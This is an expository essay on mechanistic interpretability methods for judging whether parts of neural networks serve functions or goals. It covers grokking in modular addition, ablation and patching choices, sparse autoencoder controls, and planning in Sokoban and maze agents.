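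Efficiency compares what a part achieves with the resources it uses. The rise in loss when researchers remove the part is a reasonable measure of what it achieves. It is harder to decide which resources to count, because extra weights are no disadvantage to a network unless training penalises them. If training uses weight decay, the sum of squared weights is a sensible measure. Without weight decay, there is much less reason to expect training to produce an efficient mechanism, so a bulky one is not evidence against design.

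To test reliability, researchers can check that a part works across many inputs and that training produces it again. Buss and colleagues require an adaptation to develop dependably and expect to find it in most or all members of the species, with exceptions such as traits limited to one sex. The equivalent for the robot is to train ten networks from different random starting weights, look for M in each, and ablate it wherever it appears. If only one of the ten has M, it may be largely due to chance in that network's starting weights.

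### A network that adds

Researchers have found structure suited to the task in a network that plans moves in the box-pushing game Sokoban, but the clearest case is a much smaller network. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons does addition modulo 113. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and has to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so 100 plus 20 makes 7. The researchers trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

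The method resembles adding hours on a clock face, with 113 positions around the circle. The network first converts each input into a position on several circles at once. On circle $k$, moving up by one number means turning through the angle $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, so the network represents $a$ by $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, and does the same for $b$. The attention heads and neurons then combine the two positions, using identities from school trigonometry. With $\theta$ for the first number's angle, $w_k a$, and $\varphi$ for the second's, $w_k b$, these are:

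$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\sin\varphi$$

$$\sin(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\sin\varphi + \sin\theta\cos\varphi$$

Finally, the network gives every possible answer $c$ a score, which is approximately

$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight given to circle $k$. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer.

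This network uses five of the 56 distinct frequencies $k$: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One would not be enough in practice, because with frequency 14 alone, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 and the right answer scores 1. If all five have equal weight, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4 and the right answer scores 5, because most of the waves no longer peak together at the wrong answer.

To test this account, Nanda and colleagues broke the network's output scores down into waves and set chosen frequencies to zero. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss significantly, and removing all five reduced performance to chance, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When they removed everything except the 40 wave components that belong to the five, the loss fell by 70 percent, from about $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $7.2 \times 10^{-8}$, though this makes no practical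 difference because both figures mean near-certainty about the right answer. These results are strong evidence for premises 1 and 2. There are also no layers after the output for unusual values to disrupt, which removes one of the usual worries about premise 3.

Another of their ablations is weaker evidence than it seems. The network's output depends on its neurons almost entirely through ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. When the researchers removed those directions from the neurons' activations, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from assigning equal probability to all 113 answers. But the output weights outside those directions make up less than 0.55 percent of the total by size, so the ablation left the network with almost nothing to produce an answer from. The reverse test, keeping only the ten directions, is more informative, and it halved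 the loss.

The network does well on Williams's criteria. It is economical, in that ten of the 113 directions in its output weights hold more than 99.99 percent of the total squared size, compared with roughly a tenth in a random set of weights. It is also precise. When the researchers replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas built from sines and cosines of a single frequency, the loss rose by only 3 percent. The results were broadly similar when they changed the number of layers, the prime number or the share of pairs used in training.

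The training record helps with premise 4. For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised the pairs. For the next 8,000, its loss on the training and test pairs stayed flat. Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from copies of the network at each stage and measured the loss on the training pairs. This removal raised the loss by steadily more as the flat period went on, so the network was coming to rely on the trigonometric method. It began to answer the test pairs correctly only at around pass 10,000, in a sudden late improvement known as grokking.

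Weight decay explains why training replaced a method that already gave the right answers. Memorising thousands of sums takes larger weights than the trigonometric method does, so once both methods worked, weight decay favoured the trigonometric one and gradually removed the memorised answers. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks never made the late improvement. The trigonometric method's economy is therefore evidence that training favoured it and a large part of the reason why.

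On a strict reading of selected-effect function, the network's famous ability to get unseen sums right is a by-product. Training favoured small weights and right answers to about 3,800 pairs. It never used the other 9,000 or so pairs, and right answers to those came as a side effect, much as bone is white because of the calcium that makes it hard.

The network is also an unusually easy case because it has only one task. Once the researchers had shown that training built the mechanism, there was little doubt about what it was for. It is much easier to mistake a mechanism's function in a robot that has to deliver parcels and recharge itself, and easier still in a language model.

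### What later work changed

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the method above the Clock algorithm and reports that some architectures tend to do the same sums with another, the Pizza algorithm, which works from the midpoint between the two positions on the circle. Small changes in a network's width or the strength of its attention can switch it sharply from one algorithm to the other. Networks also often run several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel, which is uneconomical.

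More recent work suggests that the two methods have a lot in common. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that both kinds of network use an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders when divided by several other numbers. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes that the architectures it studies compute the same geometric map through different intermediate steps.

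Whether the mechanism counts as reliable therefore depends on how we describe it. Bats and birds both have wings, but a bat's wing is skin stretched over long fingers and a bird's is mostly feathers. If we defined a wing by its feathers, we would conclude that flight rarely evolves the same way twice. Similarly, training seems to produce the general method reliably, while the particular steps depend on the architecture.

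The choice of frequencies may be partly luck. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses the emergence of single-frequency features as a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which some parts of a network come to dominate because their random starting values happened to suit the task. If that is right, there is a good functional reason for a neuron in Nanda's network to respond to a single frequency, but perhaps none for that frequency to be 42 rather than 43.

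### Legible features in untrained networks

Williams could only argue that chance was a poor explanation for the eye, whereas network researchers can measure what chance produces by running the same tests on an untrained network.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with a popular tool called a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of directions, using only a few at a time. Researchers call these directions features and hope that each stands for one concept. There are far too many to read by hand, so a language model describes the text that activates each feature. A language model then tries to pick out the words that activated the feature, using that description. The more accurately it does so, the higher the feature's interpretability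 score.

The researchers trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. The scores were similar in many settings and overlapped in the largest model. The method can fail when there is nothing to find, since scores were close to chance in a control that gave each word fresh random numbers every time it appeared.

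A random network still gives the same word the same numbers every time, so an autoencoder can easily find a feature that responds to a single word. One feature from a randomised model responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the name of a lighting company, Stark Raving Solutions. The automatic description of this feature was people or entities with authority over something, which is more meaning than these examples support.

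Training does make a difference, but the usual score can miss it. Heap and colleagues also found that features in later layers responded to a wider range of words in the trained models, but not in the random ones. We would expect this pattern if the later features in trained models stood for more abstract concepts. The score worked better on small models, and earlier researchers found clear differences between trained and random networks in one-layer language models and in chess. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score is not enough to show that autoencoders have learned something from trained models.

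Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. Their partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 for causal editing, against 0.72. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has found one of the model's own working parts.

Better interpretability measures may help. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares trained and untrained autoencoders on image models. Of two existing measures, TAPAScore dropped almost to zero for the untrained autoencoders, but CKNNA was higher for them than for the trained ones.

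An easily understood feature is therefore not, by itself, evidence of design. Language has structure before any network processes it, and some of that structure remains even after processing by a network with random weights. The addition network is more convincing because its inputs have no such structure. Each number is an arbitrary label that doesn't indicate that 8 comes after 7, so the circles can't be left over from the input.

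If researchers find a "Stark" feature in a trained language model, they should check whether a randomised copy has one too. If it does, the feature's legibility is not evidence that training created it. Training may still have led the model to use the feature, and ablation can help show whether the model now relies on it.

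## Ways of removing or changing a part

As Oskin (2026) points out in *Through the Looking Glass*, ablating part of a network always means replacing its output with some value, because the next layer's calculation requires a number there. Disabling a gene in a mouse is different, because the mouse's cells can have none of the gene's protein. Researchers have to choose the replacement value, and their choice can change what they conclude.

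### Replacing a part's output

Let $a(x)$ be the part's output on input $x$, and let $f(x, r)$ be the network's output on $x$ when researchers replace the part's output with $r$. The intact network's output is then $f(x, a(x))$. These are the usual replacements:

| Ablation | Replacement $r$ |
|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ |
| Mean | $\bar a$, the average of $a(X)$ over a set of inputs |
| Resample | $a(x')$, where $x'$ is another input drawn at random |
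| Optimal | $a^* = \arg\min_r \mathbb{E}\left[L\big(f(X,r),\, f(X,a(X))\big)\right]$ |

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) introduces optimal ablation, which replaces a part's output with a constant $a^*$. This constant minimizes the average of $L$, the difference between the altered network's output and the original output. Li and Janson find $a^*$ by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

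They want it because a replacement not only deletes the part's information about the input but may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Suppose a classifier has only two possible inputs and relies entirely on one part to tell them apart. Without that part's information, a sensible output would be 50 percent for each label. But if researchers copy in the part's output from the other input, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong label.

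### One part, two verdicts

Suppose that a part of the delivery robot's network outputs 4 when the charger's beacon is on the left and 6 when it is on the right. The next layer subtracts 5 and adds the result to the steering, where negative numbers mean left. During deliveries, the rest of the network easily corrects for a pull of 1 in either direction, but not for a pull of 5.

| Replacement | Part's output | Sent on by the next layer | Average squared change |
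|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 or 6 | −1 or 1 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | −5 | 26 |
| Mean | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Resample | 4 or 6 at random | −1 or 1 at random | 2 |
| Optimal | 5 | 0 | 1 |

(The averages assume that the beacon is equally often on each side, and the optimal constant is the one that minimises the squared change.)

Zero ablation passes −5 to the later layers, a value they never received in training. The robot constantly veers left and fails at both docking and deliveries, so the researchers conclude that the part serves driving in general. Mean ablation passes on 0. The robot still delivers its parcels but often misses the charger, so the researchers conclude that the part serves docking.

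Both ablations remove the same information, since neither 0 nor 5 depends on where the beacon is. For any constant $r$, the average squared change is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(a-r)^2\right] = \operatorname{Var}(a) + (\bar a - r)^2$$

The variance, 1, is the error caused by losing the information. The other 25 under zero ablation comes from removing the constant 5 that the next layer is built to subtract. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits an attention head's output the same way, into its average and the variation around it. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation.

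Mean ablation can also mislead. Suppose a part outputs either 4 or 6, with a mean of 5, and the next layer squares the difference from 5. The result is 1 in both cases, so the part passes on no information. Mean ablation would still change the result to 0, while resampling would correctly leave it at 1. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant to substitute if the rest of the network is linear in the part's output and the loss is squared error, but otherwise it can be arbitrarily bad.

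The result of an ablation also depends on which inputs researchers use. In a building where the beacon is always on the left, the part always outputs 4. If researchers collect their data only there, the mean, resampled and optimal values are all 4, so none of these ablations has any effect. They would have to include other buildings to find out what the part does.

Every ablation therefore compares a part with a chosen replacement. The robot's part counts as necessary for deliveries if its output is replaced with 0, but not if it is replaced with 5. A claim about the part's function is incomplete without the replacement and, if the replacement comes from data, the inputs used to produce it.

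### How much the choice matters in real models

The choice between zeros and means sometimes matters very little. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test on Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, that removed the five attention heads most important for a set of school maths problems. Arithmetic performance fell by about 60 percent with zeros and 55 percent with means, and general performance fell by 1 percent with both. *Beyond Importance* (2026) finds that one block in GPT-2 small, a much older model, is the most important for recalling facts under either replacement.

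Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, indicate when the choice between zero and mean ablation matters. In seven language models, they ablated the 1 percent of units that responded most strongly to each of 67 grammatical phenomena, then tested whether the model still preferred grammatical sentences. In five of the models, the drops in performance under zero and mean ablation were almost perfectly correlated across phenomena (0.988 to 0.999). Average activations in these models were close to zero, so both methods replaced the units' activations with nearly the same values. In GPT-2 XL, where averages were often well away from zero, the correlation was only 0.541.

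The choice of replacement also affected the comparison with random units. Replacing the selected units with zeros lowered accuracy by 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. With means, the drops were 7.9 and 5.8 points. The selected units still mattered more, but the difference shrank from about 6 points to 2, so the zero-ablation result alone would make them look much more important relative to random units.

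Li and Janson found larger differences when they ablated single heads and blocks in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the answer is "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11 percent as much damage as replacement with zeros, 18 percent as much as resampling and 33 percent as much as replacement with means. They attribute the extra damage from the other methods to spoofing. This is reasonable, because the optimal constant carries no more information about the particular input than the other replacements do. However, optimal ablation is lenient by design, because it measures how well the network can do with the best possible constant, which the part may never produce.

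### Patching in both directions

A resampled value comes from an arbitrary input, which may differ from the original in many ways. In activation patching, researchers choose a second input that differs in one way that interests them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Researchers run the model on the Louvre prompt and save a part's output, then run it on the Colosseum prompt and replace that part's output with the saved one. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the part carries information about the landmark. The test won't reveal parts that only detect that the prompt is in English, because both prompts are.

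Call the input that produces the behaviour clean, $x$, and the one that doesn't corrupted, $x'$. Patching can then go either way:

- Noising computes $f(x, a(x'))$. It puts the corrupted value into the clean run and tests whether the behaviour breaks. If it does, the clean value was necessary.
- Denoising computes $f(x', a(x))$. It puts the clean value into the corrupted run and tests whether the behaviour returns. If it does, the clean value was sufficient to restore it.

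Suppose the robot sets off for its charger only if one part registers a low battery and another registers that it has no parcel. In the clean run both conditions hold, and in the corrupted run neither does. Noising either part keeps the robot where it is, so both are necessary. Denoising either part alone also leaves it where it is, because the other condition still fails. Suppose instead that the robot has two beacon detectors and needs only one to dock. Noising either one alone has no effect, while denoising either one restores docking. Researchers who patch in only one direction will miss parts in one of these arrangements.

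A component that is "sufficient" in this sense may still depend on other components. Heimersheim and Nanda give a hypothetical circuit in which an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words to produce "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, but only because its saved output was computed using the word the head copied.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, work out exactly how the two directions differ. The effect of noising minus the effect of denoising is

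$$f(x,a(x)) - f(x,a(x')) - f(x',a(x)) + f(x',a(x'))$$

This is an interaction term, which measures how much the part's effect depends on the rest of the network. It is zero if their effects add. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, noising and denoising ranked GPT-2 small's attention heads almost identically (a correlation of 0.996). On the Mary and John task with all the names changed, the correlation in GPT-2 medium was 0.15. With prompts that different, which heads are listed as important depends heavily on whether the test uses noising or denoising.

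Patching and zero ablation can also lead to different conclusions about whether a part matters. Patching a part shifts the output in proportion to the difference between its old and new values, while zeroing shifts it in proportion to the old value itself. Khemais (2026) proves in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* that the size of one effect does not limit the size of the other. Suppose two parts each output 2 on input A and −1 on input B, and the network answers yes if their sum is positive. On B the sum is −2, so the network answers no. Copying either part's value from A raises the sum to 1 and changes the answer to yes. Zeroing either part raises the sum only to −1, so the answer is still no.

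A more demanding test of sufficiency keeps a set of parts and replaces everything else, and its result can depend heavily on the replacement. Oskin identified the parts behind individual predictions in a small language model. Removing those parts changed the prediction in 81 percent of cases when they were replaced with zeros, 74 percent with means and 75 percent with resampled values. Keeping only those parts and replacing the rest in the same three ways preserved the prediction in 33, 5 and 3 percent of cases. Oskin explains that much of what a model calculates lowers the score of the word it eventually chooses. Zeroing the rest of the model removes these calculations too, so the chosen word can score higher than it did in the intact model. The 33 percent figure therefore overstates how well the kept parts produce the prediction by themselves.

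*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers use these methods, describes the choice of replacement value as a trade-off. Replacing a part's value with a constant, such as zero or the mean, finds parts that affect the output in any way, including parts irrelevant to the function being studied. For example, a neuron that detects the word "dog" may affect whether a model writes "is" or "are" after it, but reveals little about how the model handles grammar in general. Swapping values between "The key" and "The keys" isolates grammatical number, but misses parts that handle grammar without responding to that contrast. The survey calls zero "not entirely principled" because a neuron's usual value may be something else. Zero is still common, partly because it needs no second input. *Thinking Sparks!* uses it because the practical versions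 of mean ablation its researchers tried often barely distinguished one group of heads from another.

### Direct and total effects

In a transformer, each part adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Later parts take this total as input, and the last step turns it into a score for every possible next word. So a part can affect a word's score both directly, through what it adds to the total, and indirectly, by changing what later parts add.

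Let $h(r)$ be the later parts' outputs when the part's output is $r$, and let $S$ be the score. Replacing $a$ with $r$ has these effects:

$$\text{total} = S(a, h(a)) - S(r, h(r))$$

$$\text{direct} = S(a, h(a)) - S(r, h(a))$$

Researchers measure a part's direct effect by removing it while holding the later parts at their original outputs. Suppose a head adds 3 to the score for "Rome", and a later head responds by subtracting 2. Zeroing the first head lowers the score by only 1, its total effect, because the subtraction disappears as well. If the later head is held at its original output, the score falls by 3, which is the first head's direct effect.

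An ordinary ablation measures a part's total effect on the output through all routes. Researchers separate these routes with path patching, which changes only what one chosen later part receives. This can show whether a head affects the output only through a second head, or acts directly while the second head adjusts the strength of its signal.

The terminology is confusing because causal mediation analysis defines effects in terms of changes to the input. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) defines the indirect effect of an input change through a part as the effect of keeping the old input but giving the part the value it would have had with the new input. This effect includes every route from the part to the output, so it equals the part's total effect.

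A part can have a large direct effect on a prediction without being necessary for it. In Oskin's small model, 53 components carry 90 percent of the net direct contribution to a prediction. Removing 13 is enough to change the prediction, but the model still makes the original prediction when all but eight components at that position are zeroed.

### Removing or adding a direction

When a concept is spread over many neurons, researchers can remove a direction instead. If $x$ now stands for a list of activations and $v$ for a direction of length 1, then $x \cdot v$ is the amount of $x$ that lies along $v$. Projecting out the direction subtracts that amount:

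$$x \leftarrow x - (x \cdot v)\,v$$

With $x = (7, 1)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, the amount along $v$ is 5 and the result is $(4, -3)$, which has no component along $v$. This is zero ablation applied to a direction, so it has the same weakness. If the amount is normally 4 or 6, researchers can add back $5v$ to get the equivalent of mean ablation.

Researchers can also make the change permanent by editing the weights. If a matrix $W$ multiplies the activations, replacing it with $W(I - vv^\top)$ gives exactly the same output as projecting the unit vector $v$ out of the activations before each multiplication.

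Steering adds a fixed amount of the direction:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens whatever $v$ stands for and a negative one weakens it. Steering with $\alpha = -5$ subtracts 5 from any starting amount, so it differs from removal, because an amount of 5 becomes 0 but an amount of 0 becomes −5. Geiger and colleagues note that steering can work on activations that are the same for every input. In that case, steering shows that researchers can control the behaviour with $v$, but not that the network normally does.

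Patching along a direction can mislead in a similar way, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains. Suppose one neuron is 1 on input A and −1 on input B, but no later part of the network uses it. A second neuron is 0 on both inputs, but changing it would change the output. If we copy the component along the direction halfway between the two neurons' axes from A to B, the activations on B go from $(-1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$. The second neuron is now active and changes the output through a route that the intact network never uses.

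### Knockouts, knockdowns and temporary inactivation

Instead of knocking a gene out, biologists can use a knockdown, which only reduces the gene's activity, often by destroying much of the RNA that cells copy from it. A knockdown is useful when losing the gene completely would kill the animal. To inactivate a brain region temporarily, experimenters may cool it or inject a drug that silences its neurons, then test the same animal again after it recovers.

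Permanently editing the weights resembles a conditional knockout. Overwriting activations, which researchers can limit to a single moment, resembles temporary inactivation. Shrinking a part's output is the equivalent of a knockdown, but researchers must still choose what value to shrink it towards. Halving the robot's 4 or 6 gives 2 or 3, so the next layer sends on −3 or −2 and the robot always veers left. Moving the output halfway to its mean of 5 gives 4.5 or 5.5, so the next layer sends on −0.5 or 0.5, a weaker signal that still steers the robot the right way.

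A lack of firing can also act as a signal in a brain. Neurons at the output of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, fire continually and hold movements back, so silencing them can release a movement, much as setting the robot's part to zero produces a hard left turn.

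## Specificity: does the goal-directed behaviour fail while the rest survives?

A well-chosen replacement value makes an ablation cleaner, but many kinds of damage would still stop a robot from docking. Premise 2 therefore requires that the effect be specific. Removing a part must impair the target behaviour more than it impairs other behaviours, and more than an equal removal elsewhere would.

Both comparisons are subtractions. Let $\Delta_M(B)$ be the fall in behaviour $B$ when researchers remove $M$. If $B'$ is some other behaviour and $R$ is a random set of parts as large as $M$, the two gaps are

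$$\Delta_M(B)-\Delta_M(B') \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta_M(B)-\Delta_R(B)$$

For the delivery robot's M, both gaps are 65 − 3 = 62 points.

"Equal" needs some care. A dozen neurons that are almost always silent are not a fair match for a dozen busy ones, because setting them to zero hardly changes anything. The random sets should match M in how much their removal changes the layer's activations, as well as in number. One random set is also too few. If researchers try 200 and only one lowers docking as much as M does, they can be fairly sure that M's effect was not luck. (Random directions do the same job when the part is a direction in a language model.)

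The comparison with deliveries can also mislead, because docking may simply be the more delicate task. Suppose the charger's contacts are narrow, so docking takes precise steering, whereas a parcel can land anywhere on a desk. A smear of grease on the camera might then cut docking to 40 runs and deliveries only to 90. That difference wouldn't show that a clean lens is specifically for docking.

### Double dissociation

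Neuropsychologists deal with this problem by looking for a second patient with the opposite deficit, which gives them a double dissociation. *Functional localization and double dissociations* (Medler, Dawson and Kingstone, 2005) gives the classic example. Paul Broca's patients, who had damage to the left frontal lobe, understood language fairly normally but could not speak. Carl Wernicke's patients, who had damage to the temporal lobe, could speak but understood little. If speaking were more delicate than understanding, Wernicke's patients should have lost their speech first. To get a double dissociation for the robot, researchers would have to find another group of neurons whose removal stops deliveries and spares docking.

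In 1994 Martha Farah showed that models whose parts all interact can also produce double dissociations. A double dissociation between speaking and understanding therefore doesn't prove that the brain has a separate module for each. Farah called the idea behind that inference the "locality assumption".

Medler and colleagues trained 20 small networks, each with 16 hidden units, to copy a pattern of eight bits, except that if the first four bits were all 0 or all 1, the network had to flip the last three. Then they zeroed one hidden unit at a time. In an average network, about five of the 16 removals harmed performance on the exceptions more than on the ordinary patterns, and about four did the reverse, so the networks showed a double dissociation. In the network they examined most closely, the ordinary patterns depended on units that encoded single bits, and the exceptions depended on units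 that had specialised in them.

So the networks had some specialisation, but it was messier than the deficits suggested. In another of their networks, which judged simple logical arguments, removing one unit caused errors only on "if … then" arguments, and removing another caused errors only on "not both" arguments. Yet the "if … then" unit also responded to "not both" arguments, which removing it did not reveal. A double dissociation would therefore rule out that docking is merely fragile, but M might still contribute to deliveries.

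### A Sokoban agent without its long-term plans

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them back, so pushing a box into a corner can make the level unsolvable. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analysed the internal workings of a network trained by reinforcement learning on levels with four boxes.

The network has 96 channels. Each channel is a grid of activations over the board, and the network carries these activations from one move to the next. The researchers inspected every channel and found that 59 hold the agent's plan. They called these path channels. A high activation in a "box right" channel at some square means the agent will push a box on that square to the right. Other path channels do the same for the agent's own steps, or combine several directions.

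The network plans by marking a few squares next to the boxes and the targets, then extending paths from them square by square until they meet. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase it if it leads nowhere. If two boxes have to leave the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the later push until the earlier one is over.

To test this account, the researchers wanted to erase the plan and nothing else. They set a channel's stored value to zero and had the network recompute the channel from the latest view of the board and the other channels. The channel could still respond to what was on the board, but it could no longer carry a plan from one move to the next. This also kept its activations closer to those the network had met in training. The solve rate on medium-difficulty levels fell by these amounts, relative to the intact network:

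| Channels ablated | Number | Fall in solve rate | Fall per channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% | 0.98 |
| Random path channels | 37 | 41.3% | 1.12 |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% | 0.28 |

The fairest comparison is between the two groups of 37 channels, where losing path channels did about four times as much harm. Dividing the harm by the number of channels gives a similar ratio for the full set, three and a half. But that assumes every channel adds the same amount, which is evidently wrong, since going from 37 path channels to all 59 added only 16.3 points, or 0.74 per extra channel. One likely reason is that the agent can't fail the same level twice, and another is that some path channels may duplicate others.

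The other channels still matter, despite the 10.5 percent figure. Some of them pass the next move to the output, and editing those changed the agent's move about 99 percent of the time. These channels hold little in memory, so erasing it does little harm. The experiment shows where the network stores its long-term plans, and a different kind of removal could easily rank the channels differently.

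### A lost goal or a lost skill?

Solving a level takes both a disposition to get boxes onto targets and the skill to work out how, so the solve rate falls if either is missing. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes between having the capabilities a task needs and using them towards the task. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, call these an ability and a disposition, and define a disposition as what a machine does when its abilities are intact. Under that definition, showing that an ablation removed a goal also requires showing that it spared the skill.

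An agent that had lost only the goal would move around competently but leave the boxes alone or push them somewhere pointless. An agent that had lost only its planning memory would still head for the targets, but would often push a box the obvious way and get it stuck. Researchers could tell the two apart with levels where every box is one push from a target, which only the agent that still has its goal should solve.

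Experiments that alter the plan instead of erasing it suggest that the goal can survive. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, built levels with a short route and a long one. They added vectors to a similar agent's activations that marked the short route as unused and pointed the agent down the long one. When they did this in the last of the agent's three layers, the agent usually still put the boxes on the targets, but by the long route. It solved 98.8 percent of one set of levels by walking the long way round, and 80.6 percent of another set by pushing a box the long way round.

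Random directions of similar length produced the long route in 27.8 and 4.1 percent of levels. The first average covers five random draws with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one draw must have produced the long route in more than two-thirds of the levels. If the researchers had used only one random control, they might have drawn that one and concluded that their own directions had no special effect.

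An earlier study of the box-pushing network, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), found similar evidence. When the researchers stopped forcing a bad plan on the network, it usually formed a better one. It also tended not to follow edits that would have got a box stuck in an obvious way. This suggests a goal that outlasts any particular plan, but the researchers offer a more mundane explanation, that they edited only one square at a time and left contradictory information on the others.

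Together, these results make lost planning memory the better explanation for the 57.6 percent fall. But the path channels may also hold some of the goal. The 2025 study argues that their activations work partly as a value function, a score for how good each move is, because targets send positive values along a path and obstacles send negative ones. The 2024 study looked for a value for each plan but did not find one. If the 2025 study is right, the ablation damaged both the planning memory and the goal, and it may be impossible to remove the goal from this network without damaging its planning.

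Training penalised the agent 0.1 points for every step, and it generally prefers shorter routes, but this preference doesn't seem to have a component of its own. The path channels don't record a route's length. Paths grow a few squares at a time, so the shorter one usually connects first and is chosen.

### Not wanting the cheese, or not seeing it

Goal-directed behaviour can also fail because the agent no longer registers the object it was pursuing. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) encountered this possibility in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, one of the earlier attempts to find goals inside a trained network. The network had learned to reach a piece of cheese, which in training was always in the top-right corner region of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

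They recorded the activations $a$ of one layer about halfway through the network, with the agent at its starting square, and computed a "cheese vector":

$$v = a(\text{cheese}) - a(\text{no cheese})$$

They then subtracted $v$ from the layer's activations at every step. In 100 mazes, this made the network much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the square where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner.

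At the starting square, $a(\text{cheese}) - v$ is exactly $a(\text{no cheese})$, and the later layers receive nothing else. The network has to act there as if the maze contained no cheese, whatever the vector stands for, so its behaviour can't show that the subtraction removed a desire for cheese. The result is informative only once the agent has moved and the subtraction no longer cancels exactly. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting $v$ still often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, though in a few mazes the agent behaved differently.

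They also tried one maze's vector in another maze. It worked only if the cheese was within about two tiles of its position in the first maze. Subtracting the vector therefore seems to have stopped the network from registering cheese at one place, which is a failure of perception. If it had weakened the network's general tendency to seek cheese, it should have worked wherever the cheese was.

Mini and colleagues could also produce the opposite error by raising a single activation out of 32,768. The agent often ignored the real cheese and walked to a spot with none, so its pursuit was intact but the network had the wrong location for the cheese.

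Eleven of the layer's 128 channels seemed to track the cheese. The researchers replaced these channels' values with values from another maze, and did the same to 11 random channels as a control. When the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, the agent's action probabilities changed by an average of 1.26 percent for the cheese channels and 0.54 percent for the random ones. When it was in the same place, the changes were 0.88 and 0.60 percent. Cheese location therefore matters to the cheese channels and not to the random ones, but most of the 0.88 percent must come from something else the cheese channels carry. These channels look more specific at the squares where the agent has to choose between routes. There, replacing their values changed the most likely move in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was elsewhere in the other maze, compared with 11 percent when it was in the same place.

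The other control is a second behaviour, going to the corner. With the cheese vector subtracted, the network could still find its way towards the corner, so its general ability to navigate had survived. The researchers also built a "top-right vector". Adding it drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there, so they had only half of a double dissociation.

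A good way to test whether the delivery robot can still see the charger's beacon is to give the beacon a second use, such as marking a left turn on the way to the post room. If the robot without M still turns left there but no longer docks, it can see the beacon, and researchers can look for a loss of skill or of the goal.

### Outcome devaluation

Animal psychologists have a test for whether behaviour depends on a goal. It relies on goals combining flexibly with new knowledge, which Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, call perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. For example, someone who wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching helps will start to stretch. A habit isn't linked to its outcome in this way, so new information about the outcome doesn't change it.

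*Investigating habits* describes an early version by Adams. Rats learned to press a lever for food. Adams then gave them the food away from the lever, together with lithium chloride, which made them ill. Back at the lever, rats with moderate training pressed less. No food arrived during this test, so the rats could not have learned from it that pressing now produced something nasty. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is bad. *Predictive representations* (2024) recounts that rats with extensive training keep pressing.

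A gentler method is to let the animal have its fill of the reward. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, the mice spent 45 minutes before the test drinking either the flavour they had earned by pressing or a different one. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had earned than after drinking the other. Each mouse did both on separate days, so a full stomach could not explain the difference.

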